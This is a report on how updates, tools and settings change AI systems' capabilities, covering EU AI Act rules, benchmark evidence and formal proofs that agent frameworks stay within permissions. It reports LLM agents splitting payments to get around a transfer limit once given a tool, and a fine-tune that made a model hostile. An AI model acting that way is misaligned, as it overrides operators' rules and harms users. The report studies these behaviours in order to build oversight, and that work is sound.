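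Retention can also fail when an output keeps its name but changes its meaning. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a hypothetical hospital that links AI systems from several vendors. One system estimates the risk of an operation, and another uses that estimate to decide how sensitive a patient's alarms should be on the ward. The first vendor then recalibrates its system on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. It still produces a risk score, but the same score now refers to a different population. The alarm system's vendor validated it with the old scores, so it may now miss patients whose condition is getting worse, even though nobody has updated it.

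### The previous version or a fixed one

The examples so far compare each update with the version that the security team approved. A developer could instead compare it with the version now in use.

For the exact set relations, it is enough that each version passes a comparison with the previous one. If *C*₂ ⊆ *C*₁ and *C*₁ ⊆ *D*, then *C*₂ ⊆ *D*, and the same reasoning works for any number of versions. Equality and retention carry over in the same way. The tolerance condition does not carry over, because if each version may score up to ε below the one before it, the *n*th version may score up to *n*ε below the approved one.

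Suppose the tolerance is a one-point drop in the extraction score, and each of twenty successive updates lowers the score by one point. Every update passes when compared with the previous version, yet the score falls from 97% to 77%. If the updates were compared with the approved version instead, the second would fail because the score would have dropped two points in total.

Containment can also drift if the declaration changes with the system. An operator might connect twenty tools over a year and add each one to the declaration the day it is connected. Every version is then contained in its own declaration, but once the first new tool is connected, no later version is contained in *D*, the set that the security team approved.

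The previous version is still the right comparison for deciding whether to adopt an update, and comparing against it makes it easier to tell which update caused a problem. A fixed reference version also becomes outdated over time. Qin and colleagues point out that rolling back a robot skill restores its old parameters, but the environment in which they worked may have changed since.

A tester should therefore run the reference version again on current items instead of relying on its old score. Suppose suppliers adopt new invoice layouts, and both the approved version and the latest one now score 94%. The updates haven't lowered the score, but the system no longer meets the promised 97%, and it would have fallen short even without the updates. Comparing versions measures the effect of the updates, but the clerks need to know whether the promised rate still holds.

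*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) combines the two comparisons in a rule for agents that propose changes to their own prompts, tools or memory. For each metric *r*, Δ*ᵣ* is the average difference in score between the proposed version and its comparator on the same kind of task.

- For main objectives, the comparator is the version in use, and Δ*ᵣ* ≥ δ*ᵣ* must hold for at least one objective, where δ*ᵣ* is the smallest improvement worth having.
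- For protected capabilities, the comparator is a fixed reference version, and Δ*ᵣ* ≥ −ε*ᵣ* must hold for all of them.

Lonkar requires the developer to set both margins before seeing any results. Permissions and similar constraints are separate pass-or-fail checks, so a high score cannot make up for a forbidden permission. Under this rule, the invoice assistant would have to retain its abilities within a tolerance and, if *D* is the permitted list, keep its permissions within *D*. This division suits the assistant because it protects both the clerks and the security team while letting the operator improve the system. However, the reference version will eventually need replacing, and each replacement allows some further loss, which needs its own statistical control.

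With several abilities, the result also depends on how the tester combines the changes. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider two distances between the original profile *C*ₒ and the altered one *C*ₐ:

*d*₁ = Σ |*C*ₒ,ᵢ − *C*ₐ,ᵢ|

*d*∞ = max |*C*ₒ,ᵢ − *C*ₐ,ᵢ|

If twenty updates each lower a different ability by one point, the largest change in any one ability is one point and the sum of the changes is twenty. If all twenty lower the same ability, both distances are twenty. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the sum because successive changes in the same direction add up exactly. But both distances count gains the same way as losses, so a model that had only improved could also exceed the limit.

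### How the law defines a changed system

Regulators face the same question when they decide whether an approved system needs new approval. The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, which include systems that rank job applicants and safety components in some regulated products. Before such a system goes on the market, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against those requirements. An assistant that reads invoices would not normally be high-risk, but the Act contains the most detailed legal answer to the question.

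Article 3(23) of the AI Act, which Pacchiardi and colleagues quote in full, defines a "substantial modification" as a change after release that was not foreseen or planned in the provider's initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or modify the intended purpose that the assessment covered. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if the system stays with its current user (European Commission, AI Act Service Desk, *Article 43*).

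Article 43(4) also covers systems that continue to learn after release. A change to such a system is not a substantial modification if the provider predetermined it at the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 128* describes a modified system as "a new AI system". Its test is slightly wider than the Article's because it covers any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a change of operating system. Recitals help to interpret a law, but the Article contains the binding definition.

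The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, amended the AI Act. It left these two provisions unchanged but postponed the high-risk requirements they refer to. Those requirements apply from 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's own list, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products under EU safety legislation. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. As of late 2026, the definition of a substantial modification is therefore law, but the high-risk requirements it refers to do not yet apply.

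The Act comes closest to defining sameness as equality in its condition about intended purpose. Schnurr notes that the definition of substantial modification covers changes in either direction, so it can include a change that takes a system out of the high-risk category. However, the condition applies to a set of purposes, which can change while the system's capabilities stay the same.

Schnurr gives the example of a company that builds a recruitment tool on a general-purpose AI system, using a prompt that turns CVs into a ranked shortlist. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has changed the system's purpose, even if the underlying model is unchanged. The model's capability set could still be the same in all four senses.

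The condition about compliance is closest to retention within a tolerance. The requirements include accuracy and robustness, and a system can get slightly worse at a task and still meet them. The condition also partly involves containment, because a new function can create risks that the initial assessment did not consider. It is still unclear how large a change has to be. In June 2026, Schnurr suggested that the Commission's AI Office give criteria, examples and, where feasible, numerical thresholds in the guidelines it was preparing.

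The initial conformity assessment remains the reference until a new assessment replaces it. All changes since the reference are counted together, so a provider cannot avoid a new assessment just by splitting a large change into twenty small ones.

But the provider also helps decide what the reference covers. Let *P* be the set of versions foreseen in the initial assessment. A move from one version in *P* to another is not a substantial modification, even if the two are quite different. Schnurr observes that providers can choose strategically how broad to make the assessment. A broad one takes more work at the start and leaves fewer changes to assess later.

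In Schnurr's main example, a retailer buys a system that its vendor has assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer's HR department then uses it to consider employees for promotion, gives it attendance and performance data, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. Schnurr thinks these changes are likely to be substantial if the initial assessment did not anticipate them.

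Smaller changes are harder to classify. The department might retrain the system on the past year's applications, which could shift its accuracy for different demographic groups. It might lower the score needed for the shortlist, which changes who gets an interview without changing any code or training data. Or the vendor might replace the underlying language model. If the capabilities were listed in enough detail, any of these changes could make the set different after the update, but whether the change is a substantial modification depends partly on whether it was foreseen in the assessment.

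**Changes agreed in advance.** The exception in Article 43(4) is also closest to retention within a tolerance, though it can permit gains as well as limit losses. In the hospital example, Schnurr assumes that a change control plan already covers recalibrating the risk score. On that assumption, the update is probably not a substantial modification of that system, even though it affects the alarms. The US Food and Drug Administration's predetermined change control plans for medical devices also specify permitted changes in advance. They too are closest to retention within a tolerance, with the tolerance written into the plan.

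This approach works only if the provider can predict what a permitted change will do. In 2025, Pacchiardi and colleagues knew of no technique that could use the amount of fine-tuning to bound the change in a model's behaviour, and they doubted that one would appear soon. Certified regions, which are sets of weight values that all provably meet a specification, are one attempt to supply such a bound. Without such a bound, a plan can specify the tests that each new version must pass, but it cannot guarantee that a version will pass them.

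Under Article 111(2) of the amended AI Act, the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates only if their designs later undergo "significant changes". The amending law's recital 39 lets a provider keep selling units of the same type and model as long as the design stays unchanged. As worded, this test is closest to requiring the same design, with room for insignificant changes. Retraining that changes how a system behaves but not its design may still count as a significant change, because recital 177 of the original Act treats the term as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification.

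EU product law more generally looks at risk. Under the Commission's 2022 Blue Guide, a handbook on product rules, the test is whether a change has altered the product's original purpose, performance or type in a way that the first risk assessment did not foresee, and whether it has created a new hazard or increased the level of risk. According to Schnurr, draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, applies a similar test to software updates. One factor is whether an update makes new kinds of attack possible. These tests come closest to containment, but they compare sets of risks, not capabilities. An update that made the invoice assistant slower and less accurate might add no new risks.

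The definition in Article 3(23) does not suit general-purpose models well, because they have no single intended purpose. For people who modify such models, the Commission's guidelines set a threshold based on the amount of compute used for the modification. None of the four meanings fits this test well. The closest is equality with a wide margin, because compute indicates the size of a change and not whether the model gained or lost abilities.

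Pacchiardi and colleagues examine several proxies for a change in behaviour, including computing, cost, and the amount and variety of data. A modifier can measure these without testing the whole model again. But the relationship between computing and behaviour depends on the method. Low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights, takes less computing than retraining every weight in the model. Adding a skill is also much harder than removing one, so the same amount of computing can have very different effects. Pacchiardi and colleagues list computing as not applicable to quantisation, which stores the weights with less numerical precision and usually makes a model somewhat worse.

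They therefore propose experiments to test how well each proxy predicts changes in a capability profile. A regulator would choose a common method of modification, apply it at different strengths to several models, and measure their profiles before and after. The regulator would use a proxy to set a threshold only if that proxy predicted the change well enough. For quantisation, for example, the regulator would store the same models at 8, 6 and 4 bits per weight and measure how much each profile changed.

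## How updates change what a system can do

Measurements from the past two years suggest that the size of an update doesn't predict its effect, so an approval process may not be able to skip retesting just because an update is small. Changing a few weights or one setting can move a benchmark score by tens of points, and an update that barely moves the average score can still change many individual answers. Most of these measurements come from a single benchmark or simulated environment, so they are better evidence that these effects can happen than of how often they do.

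### Changes to the weights

Fine-tuning can improve or weaken abilities unrelated to the training data. In a 2025 paper, *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan and colleagues trained copies of one open model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone and then tested them on other subjects. Copies trained to imitate worked solutions often lost general abilities, while copies trained by reinforcement, which rewards a model for right answers, tended to improve outside mathematics as well. A change notice that read "further training on mathematics" would have been accurate in both cases, but a customer could not have told from it whether to expect losses or gains. The invoice assistant's fine-tune on old e-mails is training by imitation, so the clerks who use it have more reason to worry about losses.

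Updates can also change a system's tendencies. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time to a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. Rerunning a programming test would not have revealed this change, nor would it reveal that a later fine-tune had restored an ability that earlier training suppressed.

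The number of weights an update changes is a poor guide to its effect. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, changed about 128,000 of the 800 million weights in Qwen3.5-0.8B, or 0.016%. The small model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The share of problems on which it repeated itself until it reached a cut-off of 32,768 tokens fell from 93% to 33.1%.

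The unedited model already scores between 44% and 52% with its long-form "thinking" mode off, which is the default. If ability means what a model can do with the best method within a budget, and the budget covers switching the mode off, the model could solve these problems before the edit. The large gain came from repairing its behaviour in thinking mode. When Astra edited Gemma 3 270M, a Google model that rarely gets stuck in loops, the mathematics score rose from 6.8% to at most 7.7%.

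Experimenters can control the size of a change more exactly with simulated robots, because they can disturb the weights by a known amount. Qin and colleagues added noise to the weights of skill modules from four training runs that used different random seeds (a seed fixes the random choices in training). They then measured the loss of reward, which is the robot's score for progress on its task. With noise of 0.2 standard deviations, the loss ranged from 1.1% to 12.7% across the four runs. With noise of 0.5 standard deviations, it ranged from 17.7% to 27.5%.

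Ordinary training was also unpredictable. With one method, peak success on a long task ranged from 23.3% to 73.3% depending on the random seed. An operator who approves a training procedure therefore still has to test the particular weights it produces.

### Compression

Compression, most often by quantisation, makes a model cheaper to run. It can also change many individual answers, though operators often treat it as neutral because average scores hardly move. *Accuracy Is Not All You Need* (Dutta et al., 2024) compared compressed models with the originals answer by answer and counted "flips", answers that went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Compressed models could have many flips and still nearly match the original's accuracy, because the losses and gains roughly cancelled out. They also wrote worse free-form answers, which multiple-choice accuracy had not predicted.

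Suppose the vendor compresses the invoice assistant's model. On the 1,000 test invoices, the assistant now gets 18 wrong that it used to get right, and 15 right that it used to get wrong. Its score falls from 97% to 96.7%, well within a two-point tolerance, even though 33 results have changed. Few clerks will notice if the 18 new errors are spread across many suppliers, but if they are all on one supplier's invoices, the clerk who handles that supplier can no longer rely on an ability that the declaration still lists.

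Chen and colleagues also found flips between two versions of GPT-4, so flips are not limited to compression. Some answers change even when the model has not, so a tester should run the original model twice and count those differences before attributing flips to compression.

### Settings and surrounding software

The clearest recent evidence about settings comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games, because several groups have run the same models on it with different surrounding software. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a set of legal actions, but isn't told the rules or the goal. The score compares the number of actions the player takes with the number people needed on their first attempt. A score of 100% means finishing every level in no more actions than the human baseline.

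In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games of the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark using the official software. That software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again at each move from a log of past actions and some brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes rerunning the model with two settings enabled. One keeps the reasoning from move to move, and the other, called compaction, summarises old context instead of deleting it. The score rose to 38.3% and the model produced a sixth as many output tokens, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026). Sol also finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first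 level on the official software.

In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues greatly raised a model's score without changing its weights. Their software has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. With this software, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, up from 13.3%. The higher score is somewhat inflated, because they took every game that scored below 80, reran it at a higher reasoning setting, and kept the better result. Even so, most of the rise must have come from the software and the settings.

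ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, replied to OpenAI in July that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons between companies fair, The Decoder reported. By September, it was publishing two scores, one for a standard setup and one for an adapted setup. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it saves, while the adapted setup has retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort, on games that it does not publish in full.

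| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The effect of reasoning effort depends on the setup. Going from low to maximum effort adds 45 points in the standard setup but less than one in the adapted setup. A tester who used only the adapted setup would conclude that effort hardly matters, which would be wrong for an operator using the standard one. More effort does not always improve the score. In the standard setup, the model did better with no reasoning than with a little. The standard run at maximum effort also cost less than the run with no reasoning ($26,098 versus $49,791).

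The next version of the model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. It scored 100% with the adapted setup and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*). It beat the best GPT-6 Astra results by 7.6 points in the standard setup and 0.1 in the adapted one. Switching from the standard setup to the adapted one added 37 points for the older model and 30 for the newer. On this benchmark, two changes in how the software handles context raised scores several times as much as the new model did.

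The adapted setup is also limited as a test for updates. When the reference version scores 99.9%, the test can show almost no improvement and may miss a loss that would appear on harder games.

The effect is probably smaller for many ordinary systems than it is on ARC-AGI-3. The benchmark's games take many moves, so a player that forgets its reasoning after each one is at a disadvantage. An assistant that reads each invoice in a single request has little to forget. Forgetting might hurt the same assistant more when it matches a year of payments to invoices, which takes many steps and a long record. An operator who changes how the system shortens old context should therefore retest the long tasks first.

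### Faults in serving

A system can also change without anyone intending to update it. In September 2025, Anthropic published a postmortem of three faults, none involving new weights, that had lowered the quality of Claude's answers during August and early September.

One fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a longer context window. It affected 0.8% of that model's requests at first, and then a routine load-balancing change raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. A second fault was a server misconfiguration that occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. In the third, new code for choosing the next token exposed a compiler bug that could exclude the most probable token.

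Users noticed the decline, but Anthropic's evaluations did not detect it, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Averages can also hide this kind of fault. A fault that affects 0.8% of requests can lower the success rate by at most 0.8 points, which is within a two-point tolerance. Conversations that reached the wrong kind of server tended to stay there, so the people in them experienced a much larger decline than the average.

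### New tools

Connecting a tool gives a model a new permission and can also change how the model behaves under the same rules. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) tested this with a simulated bank in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*. The rules limited each transfer to $1,000 and prohibited splitting a larger payment to get around the limit. They gave the same prompts and rules to two open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, in three conditions: no tools, a transfer tool that let forbidden payments through, and one that blocked them.

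The prompts came in five groups of 50. One was a plain baseline. The others presented a transfer as an internal adjustment (ambiguity), required arithmetic first (complexity), claimed administrative authority, or described an emergency (utility). None was an attack designed to break the model's rules. Each of the 250 prompts was run under three conditions on two models, for a total of 1,500 runs.

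Without tools, Llama never gave advice that broke the rules. Mistral did so in 2% of the authority prompts, 18% of the complexity prompts and 18% of the utility prompts, so the abstract's claim of "perfect compliance" in text is true only for Llama. With a transfer tool, the two models attempted or carried out forbidden payments at the following rates.

| Type of prompt | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral 7B |
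|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 63% | 0% |
| Ambiguity | 85% | 76% |
| Complexity | 82% | 57% |
| Authority | 44% | 26% |
| Utility | 12% | 18% |

In one example, the prompt was a request for a $2,000 transfer, described as an internal correction. With no tools, the model replied that the amount was over the limit. With the permissive tool, it made two transfers of $1,000. With the blocking tool, it tried to send the full $2,000.

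This experiment measures how often a model follows a rule, rather than whether it is able to. Adding the tool did not remove Llama's ability to state the rule and apply it in text, but Llama followed the rule less often under one everyday prompt. The two measures also differ, since the text-only runs count bad advice and the tool runs count attempted payments, which are impossible without a tool. Both models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the rates may not carry over to current ones. The difference between the models is more instructive than the rates, because on baseline prompts Llama went from no violations to 63% and Mistral stayed at zero. A vendor therefore cannot infer the effect of a tool on one model from its effect on another.

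Yu and colleagues also argue that guardrails can hide how often a model tries to break a rule. They report that Llama, on the complexity prompts, attempted violations in 82% of cases and completed them in 41%. That gap may be an artefact of counting runs in which no payment could complete. The two tool conditions had 100 runs in total, and a payment could complete in only 50 of them. If Llama broke the rule in 82% of those 50 runs, it completed 41 violations, which is 41% of the 100. The broader point does not depend on these numbers, because a log of completed payments omits attempts that the runtime blocked.

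Some tools let a system do more than one new thing. When ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra a sandbox for running code, the model wrote its own board parsers, search algorithms and planners for each game. A capability declaration that listed only "runs code" would leave out most of this. Tools can also have further effects when combined.

The approval tests run before the invoice assistant got the record-editing tool therefore no longer cover its conduct. Even if the assistant correctly explained in every test that only a manager can change a supplier's bank details, the security team still has to find out what it does when it can change them itself.

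### Checked and unchecked upgrades

One way to guard against harm from these updates is to check each new version before it goes into use. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of handling upgrades to a simulated robot arm's skills in grasping, aligning and placing objects: accepting every upgrade, accepting none, and accepting only those that passed four compatibility checks.

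- *Interface*: the existing planner can still call the skill without being changed.
- *Policy*: the skill stays within its permissions, and the runtime's rules cover what it can do.
- *Behaviour*: test runs show no bad shift in success, time, retries, rule violations, anomalies or recoveries.
- *Recovery*: the runtime can still recognise a failure, stop safely and restore the old version.

A version that passed went through tests in isolation, then ran in "shadow" mode, where it received the same live inputs as the version in use but did not control the robot. The software kept monitoring the new version after activation and could roll it back. The policy check is a form of containment for permissions, and the behaviour check is close to retention within a tolerance.

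The table gives the averages in the last of six upgrade rounds, over 15 runs with different seeds.

| Outcome | No upgrades | Unchecked upgrades | Checked upgrades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 65.5% | 72.9% | 67.4% |
| Unsafe activations | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Episodes with a policy violation or near-violation | 10.2% | 28.2% | 9.4% |

An unsafe activation is a new version that goes into use and leads to unsafe execution. The 60% figure has a standard deviation of 49 points, as expected if each run scored either 0% or 100%. If so, nine of the 15 runs ended with an unsafe version in use. In a smaller set of five runs, the figure was 40%, or two runs. Qin and colleagues describe the unsafe rate as escalating, but it reached 100% in the fourth round and was lower by the last. The rate may depend mainly on which faulty candidates happened to arrive in a given round.

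They also conclude that the checks preserve most of the benefit of upgrading, but checked upgrades raised the success rate by only 1.9 points over no upgrades, about a quarter of the 7.4 points gained with unchecked upgrades. The difference between checked and unchecked upgrades was not statistically significant (p = 0.094) because success rates varied so much between runs. On these figures, refusing every upgrade would have been just as safe as checking them, and nearly as successful.

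The initial checks blocked 18 of 24 faulty candidates and accepted all 18 sound ones. They caught every candidate with a changed interface or wider permissions, because both appear in the skill's manifest. The six that got through had small defects just inside the thresholds, and later stages caught them. Shadow runs detected versions that had begun to retry too often, which isolated tests never did. They found 40% of all the regressions caught before activation. When conditions changed after activation, about one in five rollback attempts failed to restore safe operation.

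Qin and colleagues acknowledge that they planted the faults themselves, in categories that match the four checks. They used the same eight types of fault for all three skills, so the 24 faulty candidates amount to far fewer than 24 independent tests. A real fine-tune can go wrong in ways that no check was designed to find. The simulation also leaves out hardware wear, communication delays and people, and it can restore an earlier state instantly, which a robot holding an object cannot do.

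The main results may come from a simpler simulation than the description of the robot arm suggests. In the reported timings, a full run of the comparison for one seed took 89 milliseconds, while checking a single candidate in the physics simulator takes two to five seconds.

### Which updates need rechecking

For the invoice assistant, the evidence supports a different recheck for each kind of update.

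| Update | What to recheck |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning or any other edit to the weights | Every declared ability, important tendencies, and any ability whose absence was a reason for approval |
| Compression | The same invoices before and after, answer by answer |
| Reasoning budget, memory or context handling | Every declared ability, starting with long tasks, in the configuration the clerks will use |
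| A new tool | The permission list, and the assistant's conduct with the tool connected |
| Faster hardware or new serving code | Stored requests, replayed to confirm that the outputs match |

The operator can reasonably skip the ability tests only for the last kind of update, and only if the outputs do match. When several updates arrive together, the operator should test each change and the finished configuration, because settings can interact, as they did on ARC-AGI-3.

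A serving fault will not trigger any of these rechecks, because nobody announces it. The operator can catch it only by testing the live service on a schedule, and a small random sample is not enough. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests, a sample of 373 has a 95% chance of including at least one affected request. But an assistant with a 97% success rate already gets about 11 invoices in 373 wrong, so one more error would not stand out. The provider can direct requests to particular servers, so it has a better chance of finding the fault if it sends the same test invoices to each group of servers and compares the answers.

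## Proving that actions stay within declared permissions

Retesting the invoice assistant after an update can show that it left the supplier records alone during the tests. Showing that it will leave them alone whatever the model outputs requires a proof. A proof is possible for permissions because the runtime carries out every action, and the runtime is ordinary software whose code an engineer can read. Computer scientists have studied for fifty years whether a program can acquire a right that nobody meant to give it, and the early results show what such a proof has to assume.

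### Whether a right can leak

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) models a computer's permissions as a table. Each row is a subject (such as a running program), each column is an object (such as a file), and each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. A fixed set of commands can change the table. Each command checks whether certain rights are present and, if they are, performs a short list of operations. Each operation adds or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or object. In one example, a command lets a process that owns a file give any other process the right to read it.

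A command leaks a right if it enters that right in a cell that lacked it. This counts as a leak even if the same command then deletes the right, because a program could copy the file in the meantime. A starting table is unsafe for a right if some sequence of commands would leak that right. Since ordinary sharing is also a leak, Harrison and colleagues advise removing trusted subjects from the table before checking whether it is safe. For the invoice assistant, that means leaving out the administrator, who can grant write access, and checking whether the remaining programs could obtain that access on their own.

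No algorithm can determine for every protection system whether a right can leak. Harrison and colleagues proved this by building protection systems that imitate Turing machines, which are abstract computers that read and write symbols on an unlimited tape. Each tape cell becomes a subject, and the symbol in the cell becomes a right that the subject has over itself. The subject for the cell being read also has a right that represents the machine's current state. Each step of the machine corresponds to one command, and the right for the final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state. No algorithm can determine for every Turing machine whether it will reach its final state. Even for one fixed set of commands, it can be the case that no algorithm gives the correct answer for every starting table.

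The construction needs commands that create subjects, because the tape has to grow. Without them, the question is decidable, but it is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, so the answer may take too long to be useful. A faster method exists if each command performs only one operation. With *g* kinds of right, |*S*| subjects and |*O*| objects at the start, a table that can leak at all can do so within *g*(|*S*| + 1)(|*O*| + 1) + 1 commands. For three rights, two subjects and five objects, that is 55 commands. But such systems are unrealistic, since even creating a file and recording its owner takes two operations.

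Harrison and colleagues point out that one can still prove a particular system safe despite this result. The result means that the designer has to restrict how permissions can change.

The take-grant model makes safety decidable by fixing the rules for changing permissions. It represents permissions as a graph, in which an arrow from one node to another shows the first node's rights over the second. A subject with the "take" right over a node can acquire any right that node has, and a subject with the "grant" right over a node can pass its own rights to it. Subjects can also create nodes and give up rights, but the graph cannot change in any other way. The textbook chapter *Foundational Results* credits Jones, Lipton and Snyder with a 1976 system in which safety is decidable in time proportional to the system's size. Deciding safety becomes a matter of checking which nodes are connected,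 which a computer can do quickly even for a large graph.

The answer holds only if every real change to the permissions corresponds to one of the four rules. If an administrator can widen the assistant's database access on a settings page that the graph leaves out, the analysis doesn't cover that change. An agent that can start other agents and write permission rules for them is closer to the undecidable case. A runtime whose fixed list only a trusted administrator can extend is much easier to analyse, because once the administrator is removed from the table, no command can add a right to it.

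### A processor on which code cannot gain authority

CHERI is a processor design that builds the capability lists of the 1960s into hardware. On most processors, a program can try to use any number as a memory address. On CHERI, it needs a capability, which contains an address, the bounds of the memory region the program may use, and permissions such as load, store and execute. On Morello, Arm's prototype, a capability is 128 bits plus a one-bit tag that marks it as genuine. Ordinary writes clear the tag, so a program can't forge a capability by writing the right bits. Instructions can narrow a capability's bounds and permissions but cannot widen them.

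Bauereiss, Campbell and colleagues (2022), in *Verified Security for the Morello Capability-enhanced Prototype Arm Architecture*, proved that this protection holds for any program. Let *R*(*s*) be the set of capabilities that code could obtain, starting from machine state *s*, by any sequence of permitted operations. If running the code takes the machine from *s* to *s*′, then *R*(*s*′) ⊆ *R*(*s*). They first proved four properties of single instructions, such as that an instruction can store a capability in memory only if it could derive it from the ones already available. The result for whole programs then follows by induction on the number of instructions. The theorem has five conditions:

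- Debuggers and the special instructions that set tags are switched off, and some other settings of the processor hold.
- The capabilities in the starting state are well formed, with bounds inside the address space.
- No exception hands control to other code, such as the operating system.
- The mapping from program addresses to physical memory stays the same.
- If the code opens a sealed (locked) capability, it could already reach the unlocked version.

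The condition about exceptions limits the result most in practice. An operating system can give a program new capabilities, so the theorem covers only the periods between such handovers.

Arm's specification of Morello has 62,000 lines, which became 210,000 lines in Isabelle, the program that checked the proof. The main proof took two people about 24 person-months. Software generated much of it, so Bauereiss and colleagues could rerun it on weekly snapshots while Arm was still changing the design, and they found several bugs in time for Arm to fix them. This approach is a practical way to keep a proof up to date, since an update takes little work if a machine can repeat most of the proof.

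The proof covers Arm's specification, not the chip, so it does not hold for hardware that departs from the specification. It also leaves out concurrency and side channels, such as information leaked through timing. *Comprehensive Formal Verification* (2025) found about 30 bugs in the design of another CHERI processor, Microsoft's open-source CHERIoT-Ibex. Four of them let code break the rule against gaining authority.

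Other proofs cover the software above the processor. *Morello-Cerise* (2025) proves that an example of protected code on Morello stays protected alongside arbitrary untrusted code. *seL4 Enforces Integrity* gives a machine-checked upper bound on how authority can change under the seL4 operating-system kernel, which holds for the kernel's C code. Neither result requires the untrusted program to be well behaved, so the same approach suits a language model, whose behaviour nobody can specify in full.

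### Containment verification

In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) apply the approach to an agent framework, the software that calls a model and carries out its requests. They treat the model as the untrusted program and prove that the framework obeys a policy regardless of the model's requests.

They first fix the kinds of action that the model can request. For the invoice assistant, these might be reading a file, looking up a supplier, saving a draft and stopping, each with arguments of a stated type. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, they declare the model as a procedure that has no body and returns one of these actions. Dafny has no other information about the procedure, so it accepts a proof only if it holds for every action the procedure could return. The proof therefore covers a model that makes mistakes, follows instructions hidden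 in an invoice or tries to get around the policy.

The next step is to define an abstract model of the framework, with a policy Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s*′), where *s* is the state before the action, *a* is the action that the AI model requests, *e* is the resulting event, and *s*′ is the state afterwards. If the framework refuses a request, *e* is an event with no effect. The proof has to show that Π holds at every step for every possible sequence of actions.

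The abstract model is not the program that runs, so a *refinement* proof has to connect them. It needs a relation that matches states of the implementation with states of the abstract model, and it has three parts:

1. The two starting states match.
2. Whenever the implementation takes a step on an action, the abstract model can take a step on the same action, with a corresponding event, and the resulting states match again.
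3. If the policy holds for the abstract step, it also holds for the matching step of the implementation.

The theorem follows by induction, and the proof is sound given its own definitions. For any sequence of requests, the starting states match, and by the second condition each real step has a matching abstract step. The policy holds for all the abstract steps, so by the third condition it holds for all the real ones.

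The theorem applies to a deployed system only under one further assumption, which Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity. Every effect that the agent can have on the outside world must pass through the typed interface and appear in the proof as an event. If a tool opens its own network connection, or the model can run Python code directly, the theorem does not cover those effects. It also does not cover faults in the operating system or the hardware. Moon and Varshney therefore recommend running the verified framework inside a sandbox to limit the damage if something gets past the framework.

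The method was tested on PocketFlow, a minimal agent framework, using an interface with four kinds of action. The policy limits file reads to a workspace folder and tool calls to an approved list, and it caps the number of steps. Claude models wrote the specifications and proofs, using 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens per run, and Dafny checked each path through the framework in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. If a larger framework needed similar amounts of tokens and time, an operator could practically redo the proof after every code change. But the evidence so far is four runs on two small workflows.

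One of those runs shows how a correct proof can be worthless. Normally the model that writes the policy can't see the framework's code, so that it can't just restate what the code does. In this run, Moon and Varshney gave it access. The workflow retrieved documents, its effects did not fit their policy template, and the model left the relevant field empty. The policy was then trivially true, just as "every call on this list is approved" is true of an empty list. Dafny accepted the proof, and so did three checks meant to catch poor specifications. Someone still has to read the policy and confirm that it applies to something.

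A policy can also cover too little. If it limited only the size of each transfer, it would permit split payments like those in Yu and colleagues' simulated bank, and the proof would still be correct. Because Π can refer to the state, the policy could also cap the running total, but only if its author thinks to include that limit.

The proof doesn't depend on the model's weights. It represents the model as a procedure that can return any action, so it still holds after a fine-tune, an increase in the reasoning budget or a switch to another vendor's model, even if the change makes the model more capable. If the code that turns the model's text into a typed action also changes, that code needs another review, because the proof assumes it is correct.

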